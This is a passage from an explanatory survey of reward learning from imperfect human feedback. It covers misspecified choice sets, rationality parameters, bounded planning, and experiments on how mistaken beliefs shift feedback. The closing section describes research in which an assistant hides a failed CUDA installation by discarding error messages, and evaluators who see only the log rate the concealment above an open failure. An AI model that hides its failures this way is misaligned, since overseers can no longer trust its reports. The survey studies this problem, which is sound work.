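Freedman and colleagues, whose shopper never noticed the cheaper peanuts, sort these errors by comparing the learner's assumed choice set with the person's real one. They first find the option in either set that is best under the person's true reward function. The error is class A if the person could have chosen that option, and class B if it exists only in the learner's set. They then add a number, which is 1 if the learner's set only leaves out real options, 2 if it only includes extra ones, and 3 if it does both. There is no class B1, because a set that only leaves options out can't contain one the person didn't have. The classes don't cover cases where the person does something outside the learner's set, because the learner can then detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

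Freedman and colleagues tested the classes in 2020 with simulated people crossing a grid with patches of lava to reach a goal in the far corner. The reward function had weights for touching lava, reaching the goal and taking each step. Each simulated person picked the best route in their own choice set. The learner then inferred the weights with the Boltzmann formula, once using the right choice set and once using a wrong one. Regret here is the return lost by acting on the second inference instead of the first. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2.

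| Class | Options the learner assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so errors about options often made no difference to what the learner did later. In class A2, the error helped slightly. This could happen with the commuter if they would take the train even with a car outside the door. A learner that wrongly assumes they have a car would then correctly conclude that they prefer the train to driving, which their real trips could not have revealed.

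Swapping the two choice sets turns a class A1 error into a class A2 error, and vice versa. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both orders of the sets are equally likely and the person would choose the same thing from either set. Swapping the sets then leaves the choice unchanged and reverses the sign of the regret, so each harmful pair is offset by an equally helpful one. Because the result averages over errors in both directions, it doesn't apply to a learner that always errs in the same direction.

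Class B3 is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the learner's set. Suppose a commuter can only take a slow bus or walk for two hours, and takes the bus. If the learner thinks the options were the bus, the train and a car, the commuter seems to have picked the slowest on purpose. If the learner had also included the walk, as in class B2, the bus would have been faster than one of the options. In one of the grids, the simulated person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. That route was the longest in the learner's set and had the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth. The average for B3 is less reliable than this explanation, because a single trial out of 24, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it.

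Most of these choice sets were random, but one test was based on a plausible human habit. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean the place to finish. In that grid, the only way to avoid the lava was to stay away from the goal. The person never considered staying away and took a long route through some lava. The learner assumed they had considered and rejected the safer route, and the learner's regret was 0.67.

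### Assuming too much or too little

A learner rarely knows the choice set exactly, so it matters whether it assumes too many options or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, which makes class A2 more likely and class B3 less likely. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends assuming a small one. In its example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. An expert could keep the cup upright, but this person can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. A learner that assumes every movement was possible infers that the person wants the coffee spilled, because most of those movements would have spilled less.

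Jonnavittula and Losey analyse a person who always picks the best option they have. They prove that a learner that assumes the person has too many options can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. Each alternative the learner assumes can rule out the reward functions under which it would have been better than the person's choice. If the learner assumes the person had no alternatives, the choice is the best available under every reward function, so the learner can rule out none.

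The two recommendations are based on different cases. The person with the joystick couldn't do what they most wanted, so they are in class B2, whereas a large set is safe in class A2, where the person could. A designer therefore has to judge how likely the best option was to be unavailable, and it often is for people who control an assistive robot through a joystick. The guarantee for small sets also holds only if the person had every option in the learner's set. A learner that leaves out several real options and adds one that the person didn't have may be back in class B3.

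The papers' findings about the learner's confidence also conflict. In the grid experiments, learners that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey's proof implies that they would be too cautious. This may be because the proof covers only people who never make mistakes. When the learner allows for random errors, an extra option can make it either more or less certain.

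Waiting for people to show what else they can do would take too long. Someone with a β of 5 who could either tilt the cup or turn it over has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's method instead generates alternatives that would have been about as easy as what the person did, or easier. It adds small slips to the movement, removes some of the joystick inputs, or holds the inputs steadier. Most of these alternatives would have spilled more coffee, so the real demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

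Ten students tried the method on a real robot arm, with controls that prevented them from doing the three tasks properly. The standard learner reproduced the faults in their demonstrations. The new method's estimates were closer to the true rewards, and the students preferred the resulting behaviour. The study is small, and its tasks suited a method that treats each demonstration as roughly the limit of what the person can do. The method could infer the wrong rewards from someone who could hold the cup level but tilted it on purpose.

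### What one rationality parameter can express

Even a learner that knows the options has to judge how good the person is at choosing among them. The Boltzmann formula represents this skill with a single parameter, β, which covers random errors but not consistent ones such as Alice's procrastination. The formula also can't represent some choices being harder than others, because the probability of an error depends only on the difference in reward.

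Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the person picks an option worth 2 less than the best. Under the true reward function, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−2β), where β is the value it assumes. This limit is 37% when β is 0.5, 14% when it is 1, and about 0.005% when it is 5. A learner that assumes a β of 5 may therefore all but discard the true reward function after one mistake.

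Assuming too low a β does less harm, mainly slowing learning. If the person picks the best option, the true reward function makes that choice at least as likely as any alternative, whatever β the learner uses. But a low β is only a partial safeguard, since halving it in the café example only delayed the wrong conclusion.

Many systems set β to 1 by default. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it by giving people a known reward function, asking them to act on it, and finding the β that best fitted their actions. In simulated grids where people made purely random errors, a learner with the estimated β did about as well as one given the true value. It did much better than a learner with the default when the person made many errors.

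They also simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped with short-sighted people, who care too little about later rewards, and with people who focus on the most intense moment of an experience, but the learner often still did much worse than one with a correct model of the bias. Estimating β brought no improvement for optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Like the Lunar Lander players, an optimist is wrong about the dynamics, and random error around the right answer doesn't look much like that, however large the error is. The best-fitting β also changed from one reward function to another, so a value estimated on one task didn't carry over to the next.

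A close fit doesn't guarantee that the learner infers the right reward function either. The Boltzmann formula fit the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people well, but it fit about equally well under every reward function the researchers tried, so the learner could predict what such people would do without knowing what they wanted.

A person's β can also depend on how they give feedback. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to navigate a grid with slippery controls and to compare pairs of routes. People compared routes almost perfectly, so the default β worked well for comparisons. It worked badly for demonstrations, which the controls made difficult. Estimating β was most useful when the learner could choose the kind of feedback, because it could then request comparisons from people whose demonstrations were unreliable.

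In simulations, the learner gained more information from comparisons than from demonstrations when β was low, even if β was equally low for both. A person who demonstrates at random will mostly produce something uninformative, but the learner can choose two routes to compare so that even an unreliable answer is useful. At high β, demonstrations were more informative. All this depends on a good estimate of β, and the calibration step requires people to pursue a reward function that someone else gives them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this will be difficult in some settings.

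### People who plan only so far

A person in a maze can go to an orange star or a blue one. They choose the orange star when the way to it is easy to find. In a second maze, the path to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, and they settle for the blue one. No reward function would lead a perfect planner to do both. Changing β doesn't explain the switch either, because the rewards and path lengths are the same in both mazes. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas use a similar example in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) to argue that the Boltzmann formula leaves out the effort of working out what an action is worth.

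They add a planning budget b, the number of steps of calculation the person does before acting:

P(a | s) = Σ p(b) · P(a | s, r, b)

Here P(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and p(b) is the probability that this person uses a budget of b. The last term is the probability that someone with reward function r chooses a after b steps of planning. The learner estimates r and p(b) together. In principle it has to work out what the person would do at every possible budget, but many planning methods improve their answer with each step, so one run of 20 steps also gives the answers for budgets of 1 to 19.

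In a test with five simulated people who could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze, the method predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The method inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each person could look, while the Boltzmann model found no significant difference between them. Conditions were ideal, since the simulated people planned exactly as the method assumed. Even so, Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining wrong predictions to errors in the inferred rewards, so knowing how far people could plan was not enough to recover exactly what they wanted.

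With real people, the method gave sensible budgets but hardly better predictions. In chess, it inferred more planning for stronger players, for stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. It predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best version of an existing method that adjusts a different part of the search. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, a Boltzmann model did slightly better than the method in one of the two main comparisons. The players' aims were known in both games, so these tests don't show whether the method can infer what a real person values.

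Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, 2020) infer unknown goals, including from plans that fail. They model a person as someone who searches for a plan until the search reaches a random limit, carries out the most promising partial plan found, and then plans again. The learner keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It drops guesses that stop matching what the person does, and extends the remaining partial plans only when they run out of steps.

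In one puzzle, a person wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. The person uses their first key on a door that brings them closer to the blue gem, then gets stuck because they needed two keys. A learner that assumes good planning takes the opened door as evidence against the blue gem, because opening it put that gem out of reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' learner allows for limited planning, so it can treat opening the door as a mistake and infer that the person wants the blue gem. Unlike the doughnut eater, who changes their mind on the way, this person wants the same thing throughout.

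In another maze, the person picks up one key, walks on, and then turns back for a second key. The new learner then changes its guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. A Boltzmann learner treats turning back as a random error and continues to favour yellow. Eight people watched ten such walks, and their judgements correlated more strongly with the new learner's (0.89) than with the Boltzmann learner's (0.51).

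The comparison of accuracy is less one-sided. A quarter of the way through the key puzzles, the new learner had identified the right gem in 74% of cases and the Boltzmann learner in 44%. By the three-quarter point, the Boltzmann learner was ahead, 80% to 74%, and it also led in the other three kinds of task. However, the researchers had given the Boltzmann learner unrealistic help by letting it use the full walks in advance to decide which parts of the problem to solve. Without this help, it never rose above chance in the key puzzles. On walks by five real people, the new learner was right 79% of the time in the key puzzles and 73% in a block-stacking task. In every test, it had a complete model of the environment and a list of 3 to 20 possible goals, which makes the problem much easier than finding out what someone wants in general.

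### Judging who is good at the task

When several people demonstrate the same task, a learner can compare them to estimate who is good at it. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates each person's skill in each situation as a single number, which, like β, represents only random error. The learner can then rely on a person where they are skilled and ignore them elsewhere.

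*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) extends the idea to systematic errors. In its model, demonstrator i acts on the reward function r + εᵢ, where r is the shared true reward function and εᵢ is that person's misjudgement of it. Each person also has their own βᵢ. The learner estimates all of these together, giving more weight to people who act more consistently. Standard IRL treats the demonstrations as if they came from one expert, and the paper proves that, under this model, the resulting policy performs only as well as the average demonstrator.

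In simulated grids, the new method's policies performed 30% better on average than standard IRL's. In one grid, the demonstrators went to a certain corner too often, and standard IRL overestimated the reward there. The new method removed most of this error. When the researchers combined expert play by a computer with recordings of people playing two Atari games, the method scored 17% higher than a comparable IRL method that ignored who had produced each recording. They examined the inferred rewards only in the grids, so the Atari result shows better play but not necessarily a better account of what the players were trying to do.

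The method can correct people's mistakes only to the extent that those mistakes differ from person to person. In the grids, the simulated errors were random and centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out. If every commuter in a town lacks a car, or every walker thinks café A is closed, the method can't distinguish that from a shared preference. Adding the same amount to r and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves all the predictions unchanged. The learner could even set r to zero and explain everything through the individual misjudgements. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large values of εᵢ, but they don't guarantee that the method finds the true reward function.

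The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which is reasonable when people are trying to score points in a game. But if they were choosing cafés, the learner would treat an unusual taste as a mistake.

### People who are still learning

All the methods above treat a person's ability as fixed while the learner watches. But people often improve with practice, and someone using a new music service may not know which genres they like until they have tried a few. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who learn by trial and error. The demonstrators moved around a five-by-five grid that contained a hole and two rewards, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4. There are 25 possible reward functions, so a learner with no evidence assigns 4% probability to the right one.

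After 181 demonstrations from someone who was still learning, a learner that assumed the demonstrator's policy was fixed gave the right reward function a probability of barely more than 4%. The reverse mistake, treating a settled demonstrator as someone still learning, was about as bad. The early demonstrations caused the most trouble, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers start recording. The learner didn't need to know exactly how the demonstrator learned. One setting controlled how far the demonstrator relied on actual results instead of their own running estimates. When its true value was 0.5, learners that assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the right reward function a probability of at least 20%.

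A person who is still learning can reveal more than an expert. Giles and Chan describe two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If chance swaps the fruit half the time, the actions make no difference, and someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either. A beginner who has just received an apple will tend to repeat the action if they like apples and to switch if they don't. The mistaken belief exposes the preference, as it did for the man who bet berries on a coin toss. In the grid, the beginner's demonstrations were more informative than the expert's when β was low and less informative when β was high. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether real people learn in this way.

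*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses changes in behaviour as evidence. Its method estimates a series of policies from small batches of behaviour recorded at different times, then infers the reward function the demonstrator is learning to pursue. It builds on earlier work that assumed the demonstrator learns by improving in small steps towards a higher return.

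### What a learning person can reveal

In May 2026, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gave proofs of what a learner can recover under two weaker assumptions about how people improve. In both cases, the person experiences the rewards and the learner sees only the person's actions.

One possible assumption is that the person's average regret approaches zero over time. Regret is the total reward they would have got by always taking the best action, minus the total they actually got. Someone who tries a restaurant's whole menu and then settles on the best dish satisfies this assumption, because the reward lost on the early meals becomes negligible when averaged over many later ones. The learner can find the best dish by guessing that it is whatever the diner ordered last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the limit on the diner's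 own regret, so the learner's average loss also approaches zero. When there are many situations, the learner remembers the last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most 1 per situation.

But the learner can't find out how much the diner likes the other dishes. Suppose the diner orders dumplings every time. They have no regret whether dumplings are the only dish they enjoy or they like every dish equally. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these reward functions, and observing more meals doesn't help because they are all the same. The paper proves that in the worst case the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of observations, whatever method the learner uses. This matters when circumstances change. For example, if the restaurant runs out of dumplings, a learner that knows only the diner's favourite can't tell what to order instead.

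Under the other assumption, the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that get closer to the truth over time. They never stop choosing worse options, and how often they choose each one depends on how much worse it is. The learner can therefore recover the reward values with the same calculation that put the train 0.85 above the bus, taking the logarithm of the ratio between choices and dividing it by β.

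The person's later choices eventually outweigh the early ones, so the learner doesn't need to work out when the person stopped learning. In an invented example where β is 1, a diner who knows two dishes well would order the better one 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. For the first 20 meals, the diner can't tell the dishes apart and orders each equally often. If they order the better dish 90% of the time after that, the learner estimates the gap at 1.52 after 100 meals in total, 2.11 after 1,000 and 2.19 after 10,000.

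The two results are compatible because a Boltzmann chooser with a fixed β keeps making mistakes, so their average regret doesn't vanish. A person who learns to choose better leaves less evidence about the options they don't choose. The result for Boltzmann choosers also requires the learner to know β and the person to have tried every option at least once, which a commuter without a car can't do. The person's own estimates must also approach the truth, so the result doesn't cover a walker who goes on believing that café A is closed. When actions lead from one situation to another, the learner recovers the long-run value of each action, most accurately in the situations the person visits often.

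The paper leaves two conjectures open, both about Boltzmann choosers. They concern how far the learner's predicted choice probabilities are from those of a person who knows the true rewards, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first is that, for a single repeated choice, some method keeps the total divergence below a constant times β√(nT), where n is the number of options and T the number of observations. The second is that a similar limit holds for choices across many situations, growing with β√T and with a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions. Proving these conjectures would give limits on how often and how badly the learner misjudges the person's best action. The limit already proved for reward values becomes weaker the more rarely the person chooses their least favourite option, but the conjectured limits don't depend on how often they choose it.

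## Do mistaken beliefs change the feedback that real people give?

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated people. A researcher who programs a simulated person to act on a false belief already knows that the belief affects the behaviour. With real people, this has to be tested. Gong and Zhang's coffee robot experiment doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs, because people's wants also differed between the two robots. A better experiment gives everyone the same goal and randomly varies only what they believe. Two recent studies attempt this, one by changing what people believed about the ground an agent walks on, and the other by changing what they believed about the AI's own ability.

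### Planning a route past the holes

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, to help a cartoon elf called Elfie plan a walk. Elfie has to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. A short route passes right beside the holes, and a longer one keeps clear of them.

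The better route depends on the ground. On stable ground, Elfie always moves as planned. On slippery ground, whenever she is on a tile next to a hole, she has a one-in-three chance of sliding towards it. The researchers calculated the best routes for both kinds of ground on each of 20 maps. They used the same reward function every time: −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant maps that showed either dry grass or ice. Participants later read a message, also randomly chosen, with new information about the ground. One version described the tiles as stable and the cliff edges as "completely safe". The other described the tiles as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. Both added that Elfie was always safe on tiles away from the edge. The researchers wanted to change people's beliefs without giving orders, so neither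 version specified a route. The goal was always to reach the cookie and avoid the holes.

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. Watching her cross an icy edge safely might have changed their beliefs about the ice, and the researchers would then no longer have known what each person believed.

After reading the message, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the cliffs. They then gave three kinds of feedback, in random order, on five maps each. For comparisons, they chose between two routes. For corrections, they dragged points on a proposed route to new places. For interventions, a variation on switching a robot off, they placed up to five obstacles that made Elfie stop and plan again from there. The researchers scored the resulting routes by how much closer they were to good routes for slippery ground than to good routes for stable ground.

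### Splitting the effect in two

Chance decided who read which message, so a systematic difference in feedback between the two groups is an effect of the message. Shaheen and colleagues also wanted to know how much of that effect came from the change in people's beliefs about slipping. They used mediation analysis, which, as *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* explains, divides a total effect into an indirect effect that passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator, and a direct effect that doesn't. Here the mediator is the slip rating:

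indirect effect = a · b

The number a is the message's effect on the slip rating, and b is how much feedback changes with the rating among people who read the same message. The direct effect is the message's effect on feedback among people with the same rating. The table gives the effect of reading the safe message instead of the danger message, with ratings and feedback in standard deviations.

| | Maps showing grass | Maps showing ice |
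|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on the slip rating (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of rating (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a · b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The negative signs mean that the safe message moved feedback towards the short routes. The two effects add up to about one standard deviation in both settings, which is a large change. The indirect effect makes up about 56% of the total on grass and 33% on ice. The gap between the two indirect effects could be due to chance, since its interval (−0.641 to 0.102) includes zero.

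The estimate of b is less secure than the estimate of a. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that randomising a treatment doesn't randomise the mediator, because each person's score on the mediator is partly their own response to the treatment. A timid participant might rate slipping as likely and also prefer long routes, even if the rating didn't cause the preference. Shaheen and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for slip ratings and a route that each person gave before reading the message. Other differences between people could still have affected the estimate of b.

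### What the direct effect leaves open

The direct effect is whatever the slip rating doesn't explain, and it could have several causes. The danger message opened with "BE CAREFUL!" and the safe one with "Relax", so some participants may have taken them as hints about which route the researchers wanted and complied. The tone might also have changed how much people minded a fall, which would have altered the reward function that the experiment was designed to keep fixed. Shaheen and colleagues add that planning may have seemed harder when the ground was dangerous.

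Part of the direct effect may also come from beliefs that the rating didn't capture. One question with five possible answers is a crude measure of what someone thinks about the ground. Random error in measuring a mediator tends to make b too small, and the analysis then counts some of the belief's influence as direct. According to *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding*, studies that use mediation analysis rarely discuss this problem.

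Compliance can also inflate the indirect effect. Someone who is playing along may rate slipping as likely and then choose a long route without believing the message. Their answers look the same as those of someone the message persuaded, so the total effect is better established than its division into direct and indirect effects.

Elfie never moved, so neither message was true or false, and a belief in this study counts as mistaken only relative to the dynamics a learner assumes. A learner that assumes everyone knows the ground is stable might infer that people who read the danger message like long walks. Shaheen and colleagues describe this error but did not fit a reward function to their data, so they did not measure how large it would be.

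They found no detectable difference between comparisons, corrections and interventions, either in the direct effect or in how strongly feedback depended on the slip rating (all p-values were at least 0.43 on grass and 0.12 on ice). They conclude that switching to another kind of feedback would not remove the problem. This is plausible, because although comparisons may reduce random errors, as Ghosal and colleagues found, a person who wrongly thinks the ground is slippery will still believe it when making a comparison. However, each test used only about half the sample, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

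### Three models of what an evaluator judges

An evaluator can understand the terrain perfectly and still be wrong about the AI that walks on it. Whether this mistake affects a comparison between two clips depends on what people judge when they watch a clip, and researchers have proposed several models of that judgment. In each model, the evaluator scores both clips and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula, with the score in place of the reward.

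The models differ in the score they use. Two use the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the expected return from situation s if the AI follows some policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and then follows that policy.

| Model | Score of a clip | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) | The rewards in the clip |
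| Regret-based | Σ γᵗ · A*(sₜ, aₜ) | The actions, assuming the AI behaves perfectly afterwards |
| Belief-based | Σ γᵗ · Aᵇ(sₜ, aₜ) | The actions, given how the evaluator expects the AI to behave afterwards |

The sums run over the steps t of the clip, and γ is the discount factor. A* is the advantage under the best possible policy, and Aᵇ is the advantage under the policy the evaluator believes the AI will have after training.

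Standard RLHF uses partial return, the sum of rewards within a clip, which can give strange results for short clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip, so partial return ranks the clip of the car about to crash higher. The regret-based model ranks the clip of the escape higher, because the driver did the best thing available.

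Knox and colleagues compared the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who judged clips of a delivery van on a grid. The regret-based model predicted the preferences better, with an error of 0.57 against 0.62 for the partial-return model, although most of the variation in people's answers remained unexplained. Guessing would score 0.69 and perfect prediction 0. The regret-based model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, but Knox and colleagues had deliberately made this difficult.

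Dandekar and colleagues proposed the belief-based model because an AI's behaviour after training is usually far from perfect. In their main example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or by a long road well away from it. An evaluator who expects perfect driving prefers the short road. But if training produces a car that can't follow that road exactly, or that drives badly after the end of the clip the evaluator judged, the car may go over the edge. In that case, the evaluator should have preferred the long road.

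Invented numbers can illustrate their simplest version of this choice. An evaluator compares two clips, each showing one action. In one, the AI makes a safe move and ends up with 0. In the other, it makes a risky move, and its next action, which the clip doesn't show, will either gain or lose 10. There is no discounting, and β is 1.

Under partial return, both clips score 0, so the evaluator is equally likely to pick either. Under the regret-based model, the evaluator assumes that the AI will gain 10 afterwards, and picks the risky move more than 99.99% of the time. Under the belief-based model, an evaluator who expects the AI to choose the wrong next action 70% of the time values the risky move at 0.3 · 10 − 0.7 · 10 = −4, and picks the safe one 98% of the time. If this evaluator is right, an AI trained to take the risk loses 4 on average. If the AI would always choose correctly, training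 it to make the safe move gives up a gain of 10.

A related model, from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), covers beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about the AI. It assumes that a person scores a clip by its rewards plus their own estimate of what will follow, whether or not that estimate is right. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so they prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that uses the regret-based model and is given the real layout infers that something valuable is on the left. With Marklund and Van Roy's model, the learner can attribute the preference to the person's estimate of the future and keep it out of the reward function.

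### The cost of misjudging the AI

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a wrong belief about the AI can cost. They start from an ideal belief, defined as one that would lead an evaluator to give the most useful answers to a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose the evaluator's estimate of the value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ. Then

J(trained) ≥ J(best) − δ / (1 − γ)

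J(trained) is the expected return of the policy that results from the evaluator's answers, and J(best) is the highest return that any answers to those comparisons could have produced. If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The division by 1 − γ accounts for the worst case, in which the AI faces the same situation at every step and gets it wrong each time. An error about a situation the AI rarely faces reduces the return much less.

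For several errors, the paper replaces δ with the largest. This works if the errors are in different situations. If an evaluator underrates the best action and overrates another in the same situation, the errors add up, and the loss can be almost twice the stated limit. The theorem also assumes that each comparison covers a single action, that evaluators never answer at random, and that the AI learns a separate action for every situation. But in a neural network, an error about one situation can affect behaviour in others.

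Ideally, evaluators would believe that the AI will be perfect if there were unlimited comparisons without random errors and the AI could learn any policy. When something limits the AI, such as a robot's unreliable motors, evaluators should instead judge with the best achievable policy in mind.

Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators on a seven-by-seven grid, where two cliff squares lie between the start and the goal. Regardless of training, the AI took a random action a fixed percentage of the time. The evaluators assumed a value for this percentage, which could be right or wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

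| Random actions the evaluator assumes | AI really takes 0% | AI really takes 10% | AI really takes 30% | AI really takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception is the AI that took 10% of its actions at random, which did better when evaluators assumed it was perfect. Assuming perfection harmed the two least reliable AIs, because they learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off, but the losses were fairly small, at 0.37 and 1.09. Underestimating an AI could do much more harm. When evaluators assumed 30% random actions and the AI took none, its return fell by 6.21. These results come from one grid, and a layout with more cliffs could give a different balance,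 but they suggest that telling evaluators to be pessimistic about an AI would not be a safe default.

### Watching a car crash before judging it

To find out whether real people's answers depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues had 259 people compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws and successfully overtook a slower car. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group saw no video.

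Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster and a more cautious way to drive, both legal. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. Overtaking saves time, but people have more reason to prefer it if they trust the car to get back into its lane.

After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed a few more to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crashes would have a more cautious average than a randomly chosen person who had seen the good driving about 65% of the time.

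Neither the people who saw the crashes (p = 0.229) nor those who saw the good driving (p = 0.847) differed detectably from the control group, so the study can't show whether the crashes made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both.

The link to beliefs is also less direct than in the Elfie study. After the video, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and the language model GPT-4 rated how safe each comment made the car sound. Comments from people who had seen the crashes got lower ratings. But Dandekar and colleagues didn't test whether those ratings accounted for the difference in preferences. Watching a crash could also make someone more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car.

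The attention checks removed 44% of participants, and the main test used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Both filters came after the videos, so if a video affected who passed the checks or how confident people felt, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. Dandekar and colleagues defend the confidence filter by arguing that unsure answers on survey platforms often come from people who are rushing.

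The instructions may also have affected people's answers. Participants were told that their answers would be used to improve a self-driving car, which was meant to make them think about how a learning car might behave. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that training people, or in some settings just rewording the question, can change which preference model their answers fit, even though the reward function stays the same. Evaluators who are only asked which clip is better might pay less attention to what the car can do.

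### From changed answers to wrong rewards

Both experiments support the claim that people with the same task give different feedback when they hold different beliefs. The Elfie study gives stronger evidence because its effect was larger and it measured the relevant belief in each person. But both studies used strong manipulations. Few evaluators will have just read that the ground is extremely slippery or watched the AI crash, so everyday differences in belief may have smaller effects. In the driving study, even a video of crashes didn't detectably change people's answers compared with seeing no video.

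Neither team trained an AI on the answers it collected from people, so the experiments don't show how much worse the resulting behaviour would be. The grid results show that the effect on behaviour can vary widely even when the evaluator's error is known exactly. Gong and Zhang did infer rewards from real people's ratings, but their study was small.

Beliefs about what an AI will do next matter most when evaluators judge part of a longer task. If they compare two complete answers to the same question, the AI does nothing further after either one, so all three preference models make the same prediction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models has used comparisons of this kind, and expect the differences between the preference models to matter more as training moves to longer tasks. Beliefs about the world, however, can affect even a comparison of complete answers.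 Someone who compares two computer programs without running them has to imagine what each would do, as Elfie's helpers had to imagine the walk.

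## What does training reward when evaluators see only part of what an AI did?

Evaluators also have to guess what happened when an AI does part of its work out of sight, and they judge the AI on that guess. For example, someone who asks an assistant to install software may then read a log that leaves out a failed step. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what RLHF teaches the AI in this situation.

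Researchers had already seen evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand, and others have studied evaluators who are short of time. Lang and colleagues' contribution is mainly mathematical. They assume that evaluators can't see everything but otherwise behave exactly as standard RLHF expects, and they prove what can still go wrong.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, install CUDA (a package that lets programs do calculations on the card), or install CUDA with a few extra characters in the command that discard any error message. The evaluator sees only the messages that these commands print. A successful installation prints the same message with or without those characters. If the installation fails with its errors discarded, it prints nothing, so the log looks exactly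 as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers.

The drivers are worth 1 to the evaluator and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, which measures how much the evaluator minds the concealment. In the table, r is 1.

| What happened | What the log contains | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |
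| CUDA failed openly | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the assistant hid the error | Drivers installed | −5 |
| CUDA installed, with or without error messages switched off | Drivers installed, CUDA installed | 11 |

Suppose an evaluator who reads only "drivers installed" thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The evaluator then values this log at 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−5) = −2, and correctly values a log with an error message at −4. The evaluator therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, even though the hidden failure is worse, at −5.

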